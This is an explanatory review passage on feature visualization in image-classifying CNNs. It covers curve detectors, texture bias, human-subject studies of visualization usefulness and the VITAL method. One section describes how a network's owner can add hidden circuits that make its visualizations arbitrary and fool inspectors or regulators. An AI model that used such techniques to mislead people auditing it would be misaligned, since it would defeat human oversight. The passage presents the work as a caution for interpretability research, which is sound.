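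Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing their activations. The groups separated clearly by activation. But strong activations are so rare that most positive activations are weak, and many of the weak ones came from images he had not labelled as curves.

How much this matters depends on whether we count images equally or weight them by activation. If a channel has an activation of 1 on each of 99 images and 100 on one other, that one image contributes about half of the total. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of channel 379's total activation. Some of the rest may be labelling errors, because many images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated turned out to contain faint curves.

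Photographs can also mislead through correlation. Many of the images that most activated channel 379 showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. To find out, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight in channel 379. These products and the bias sum to the channel's activation before the ReLU. The largest contributions came from curves in the images.

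The researchers also drew simple curves as stimuli. These produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, and the curves with the strongest activations were similar in orientation and curvature to the optimized image. Colour and brightness made little difference, and the channels responded to a wide range of radii. Angles also activated the channels, mainly when one of the two lines matched the direction of the preferred curve. The response grew as the researchers rounded the corner.

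The channel's response to plain drawings of curves is strong evidence for a shape feature, because the drawings contain no fur, bark or fabric. It also shows that one curve is enough to activate the channel. However, tiny changes in orientation or curvature sometimes changed the activation dramatically, so "detects curves" describes the channel's general behaviour better than its response to any particular drawing.

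Drawings can also be misleading. Channel 406 of mixed4a responded to upward-facing curves, but also to curves at two other angles. Photographs suggested this was because the channel responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues consider it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

Some details remain unexplained even after these tests. The optimized images for curve detectors contain short lines at right angles to the curve. These lines may reflect real objects, such as the marks around a clock face, or be a side effect of how the network computes curves. The researchers considered several explanations and did not clearly favour any of them.

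Some features are neither textures nor objects. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes early channels that respond to boundaries with fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. Filling the whole receptive field with either kind of detail would remove the boundary.

A single channel may also be the wrong thing to visualize. Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on early layers of GoogLeNet, with eight times as many features as channels in mixed3a and mixed3b. At least some channels that had seemed uninterpretable contributed to interpretable features. A confusing channel image may therefore show part of a feature that several channels represent together.

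### Texture bias in a whole network

A channel can detect a texture without the classifier as a whole relying mainly on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested what classifiers rely on by showing networks and people pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The ImageNet-trained networks tended to go by the texture and people by the shape. When they trained a network of the same architecture on images with altered textures, it relied much more on shape.

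The channel objective tiles curves as readily as fur, so a tiled channel image is not evidence that a network is biased toward texture. Curve detectors are not evidence against this bias either, because a network can detect curves in mixed3b and still give more weight to texture when it classifies an image. To find out what the classifier relies on, a researcher has to change the shape or texture of an image and look at the final prediction.

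### Can people use the images?

Even a correct picture is of limited use if people can't tell from it what a channel will respond to. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could do this for channels of GoogLeNet. Participants saw reference images for a channel and then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. One had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one, which made the task as easy as possible.

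The synthetic reference images were made with the 2017 method, using the channel objective, which averages over all positions. In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic references and 92 percent with natural photographs. They also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

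A second experiment with 23 participants varied the number and type of reference images. With one strongly activating image, accuracy was 64 percent for synthetic images and 73 percent for photographs. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy was 72 percent for synthetic images and 91 percent for photographs. Participants familiar with convolutional networks did no better than others. Channels that the researchers had picked for their clear images gave slightly better results than random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

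Synthetic images clearly helped, but photographs helped more, perhaps because the two images to choose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues considered this objection and answered that the purpose of such methods is to explain how networks respond to natural images. That is a fair answer for most uses. But optimization is supposed to separate what causes an activation from what merely occurs alongside it, and a person can do well on this task by recognising the latter.

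*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the images help people understand what causes a channel to activate. The experimenters made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered a 90 × 90 pixel square in each. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

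The experiment recruited 323 people online, with 50 in each of five main conditions, and covered channels from nine layers. The conditions differed only in the reference images:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or photographs mixed with synthetic images | 66–67% |

Synthetic images helped people more than having no reference images, but no more than photographs did. Without references, people still scored above 50 percent, possibly because they could guess that covering the main object matters more than covering the sky. The references raised the score by only about seven percentage points.

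The two studies support using photographs alongside or instead of synthetic images. They provide little evidence for choosing between neurons and channels, because both used only channel images. Borowski and colleagues left images centred on a single neuron to future work.

### What an average over positions can validate

Zimmermann and colleagues define a unit's activation as the average over all the neurons in a channel, and this average determines which answers count as correct. In the earlier example, a photograph with a single ear averaged 0.51, although one neuron reached 100. A photograph that activates every neuron at 5 would therefore count as stronger.

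Someone who correctly learned from a neuron image that the channel detects ears might choose the photograph with the ear and be marked wrong on the test. The same problem affects the choice of reference photographs. Ranking a dataset by average activation favours photographs full of a pattern, while ranking it by the most active neuron favours those with one excellent example.

If people can use the images to predict which photograph has the higher average, the images still contain useful information about the channel's total response. But the test can't show whether one copy is enough or whether the parts need a certain arrangement. In the ring example, the averages of the curl channel and the curly hair channel differ by a factor of five for every image, so any question about which of two images has the higher average would have the same answer for both channels.

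Averaging also affects the occlusion test. The covered square takes up about 16 percent of a 224-pixel image. If a channel responds evenly to grass across a whole photograph, covering any square lowers the average by roughly the same amount, so participants have little to predict. If it responds only to a dog's nose, covering the nose may remove nearly the entire response. Accuracy may therefore differ between texture and object channels even if their images are equally clear.

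A better test for neuron images would measure one neuron's activation on crops the size of its receptive field, as Cammarata and colleagues did. Participants could then look at one copy of a pattern, several copies or rearranged copies, and predict how the activation changes.

### Matching real activations

If repetition makes images hard to interpret, one solution is to stop maximizing the activation. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead generates an image whose activations have a similar distribution to those of real reference images. For a class, the references are 50 random photographs from that class. For a channel inside the network, they are the 50 image patches with the highest average activation, each from a different photograph.

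The method compares the activations within each channel by rank. Suppose a channel has activations of 8, 6, 7 and 5 at four positions in the generated image, and the sorted activations for the references average 0, 0, 1 and 9. The method pairs 8 with 9, 7 with 1, and 6 and 5 with 0. The mean squared difference is 24.5, and the optimization reduces it by strengthening the first activation slightly and weakening the other three. An image with many strong copies of a feature therefore scores badly unless the references also have many.

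For channels inside the network, Görgün and colleagues also weight each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the target channel. Otherwise, the image for a channel that detects birds' beaks might include grass, because birds often stand on grass.

A lack of repetition in such an image does not show how many copies of the pattern the channel needs, because the references largely determine that number. Scoring the patches by their average activation also favours patches that the pattern fills, so a texture and a repeated shape could both score well, as with the ordinary channel objective.

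Görgün and colleagues tested the images on people in two studies. In one part of the first study, 58 participants rated how well images for ten targets inside the network matched the real patches that activated those targets most. VITAL received far more high ratings than MACO, which Zhou and colleagues also compared with their diffusion images. This is partly a test of what VITAL optimizes, since the method makes its images resemble such patches. In another part, participants described class images in their own words without being told the class. VITAL did best there too, and this result is more convincing because the participants had no reference to match.

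In the second study, 42 participants did the occlusion task with four classes and nine channels of ResNet50. "Fourier" refers to the 2017 method of adjusting waves instead of pixels.

| Method | Correct, classes | Correct, inner channels | Mean confidence for inner channels (maximum 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 90.5% | 87.3% | 2.05 |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% | 2.14 |
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% | 2.43 |

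VITAL's lead of six to eight points for inner channels is encouraging, but nine channels are a small sample. The experiment also compared only synthetic images, so it doesn't show whether VITAL's images would beat photographs. The accuracies are much higher than in the 2021 experiment, but the two experiments used different networks, participants and channels.

For 90 targets inside ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared the activations produced by synthetic images with those produced by the 50 photographs that activated each target most. The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random synthetic image has a higher activation than a random photograph from this set, was 0.31 for Fourier, 0.26 for MACO and 0.56 for VITAL. Surprisingly, Fourier and MACO, which try to maximize the activation, usually produced lower activations than the top photographs.

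The transformations may explain this. For Fourier and MACO, the program took random crops, on average a quarter of the full size, and enlarged them to 224 pixels before showing them to the network. If the final test used the whole image, every pattern would have appeared much smaller than during the optimization. Random crops could also encourage repetition, because each crop has to activate the target and could miss a pattern that appears only once. Repeated patterns can therefore come from the transformations even when the objective is a class score or a single neuron.

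### Networks that produce misleading images

The problems so far arise in ordinary networks. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) shows that someone who controls a network can also make its visualizations almost completely arbitrary.

Their first method adds a small circuit to GoogLeNet. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. A separate classifier E outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one. With a large constant k, the circuit computes

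B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C.

Suppose k = 100, the doughnut unit's activation D is 20, and the feather unit's activation F is 7. For a natural image, B is max(0, −80) = 0 and C is 7, so A equals F. For a synthetic image, B is 20 and C is max(0, −93) = 0, so A equals D. During optimization the gradient flows only through the doughnut unit, so the resulting image for A shows a doughnut, even though A detects feathers in natural images.

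The classifier distinguished the two kinds of image with 99.49 percent accuracy, even though the synthetic ones included unfinished images from many stages of optimization. After Geirhos and colleagues added the circuit to every unit in the last layer, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. They could swap the units' pictures or replace them with the Mona Lisa.

The second method, which needs no classifier, adds units that stay at zero for photographs but turn on at the much higher activations that the visualizations reached in these experiments. In one layer of ResNet-50, this made the visualizations of all 512 channels nearly identical without changing ImageNet accuracy.

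An inspector could still discover the first circuit by visualizing the units inside it. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this and note that any particular trick is easy to detect once people know about it. They don't expect most developers to manipulate their networks, but the experiments show that a regulator can't rely on these images alone to check a network from a developer it doesn't trust.

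Suppose we know only which images produce a unit's lowest and highest activations, 0 and 1. One possible unit stays near 0 except on images very close to the one that activates it most. Another stays near 1 except on images very close to the one that activates it least. Both units produce the same two visualizations, but they respond in opposite ways to almost every photograph. Without more information, the safest prediction for a new photograph is 0.5, which can be off by as much as 0.5.

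Geirhos and colleagues prove that this problem exists for neural networks in general, even when we know the unit is piecewise linear, as in a network with only linear layers and ReLUs. For every unit, there is another with the same best and worst images for which the prediction fails. The proof covers only the worst case, and they leave open whether ordinary training often produces such units.

The 82 percent accuracy in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment suggests that real channels are usually more predictable than the worst case. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out a guarantee for all units but allows good predictions for some. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always combining them with other methods, such as photographs. The curve-detector study largely follows this approach, using the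 optimized image to form a hypothesis and photographs and drawings to test it.

### Do photographs and visualizations take the same path?

In an ordinary network, a good visualization of a cat should activate many of the same neurons in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues checked this for ten classes in GoogLeNet, using ten visualizations per class. They measured the rank correlation between the activations for two images in each layer, then rescaled it so that 1 was the average for two photographs of the same class and 0 was the average for two photographs of different classes.

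The visualizations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, meaning that a synthetic image of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

A reviewer suggested that the visualizations might fail simply because they are unlike the training data. The researchers repeated the comparison using baselines from two other sets of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. In most layers, photographs of the same class from these sets were still much more similar to each other than the visualizations were to ImageNet photographs. So an ordinary change of dataset can't explain the result, but visualizations may differ from photographs far more than these datasets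 differ from ImageNet.

Another possible explanation is position. The largest layer in the comparison has 802,816 values (112 × 112 × 64), so the correlation compares individual neurons, not channel averages. If a photograph has a cat's ear on the left and the visualization has one on the right, the same channel is active in both, but at different neurons. Two photographs of cats can also differ in this way, but photographers tend to put the subject near the middle, while a class visualization may spread fragments across the canvas.

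This could lower the similarity most in early layers, where the grids are fine, and least near the output, where the grids are coarse or the layers have no positions. The reported rise towards the end of the network fits this explanation, but it also fits the original one, since the optimization directly targets the last layer. Averaging each channel over all positions before calculating the correlation would help distinguish them. A similarity still near zero would mean that the visualizations activate different channels, while a sharp rise would mean that much of the difference comes from where the patterns are and how often they repeat.
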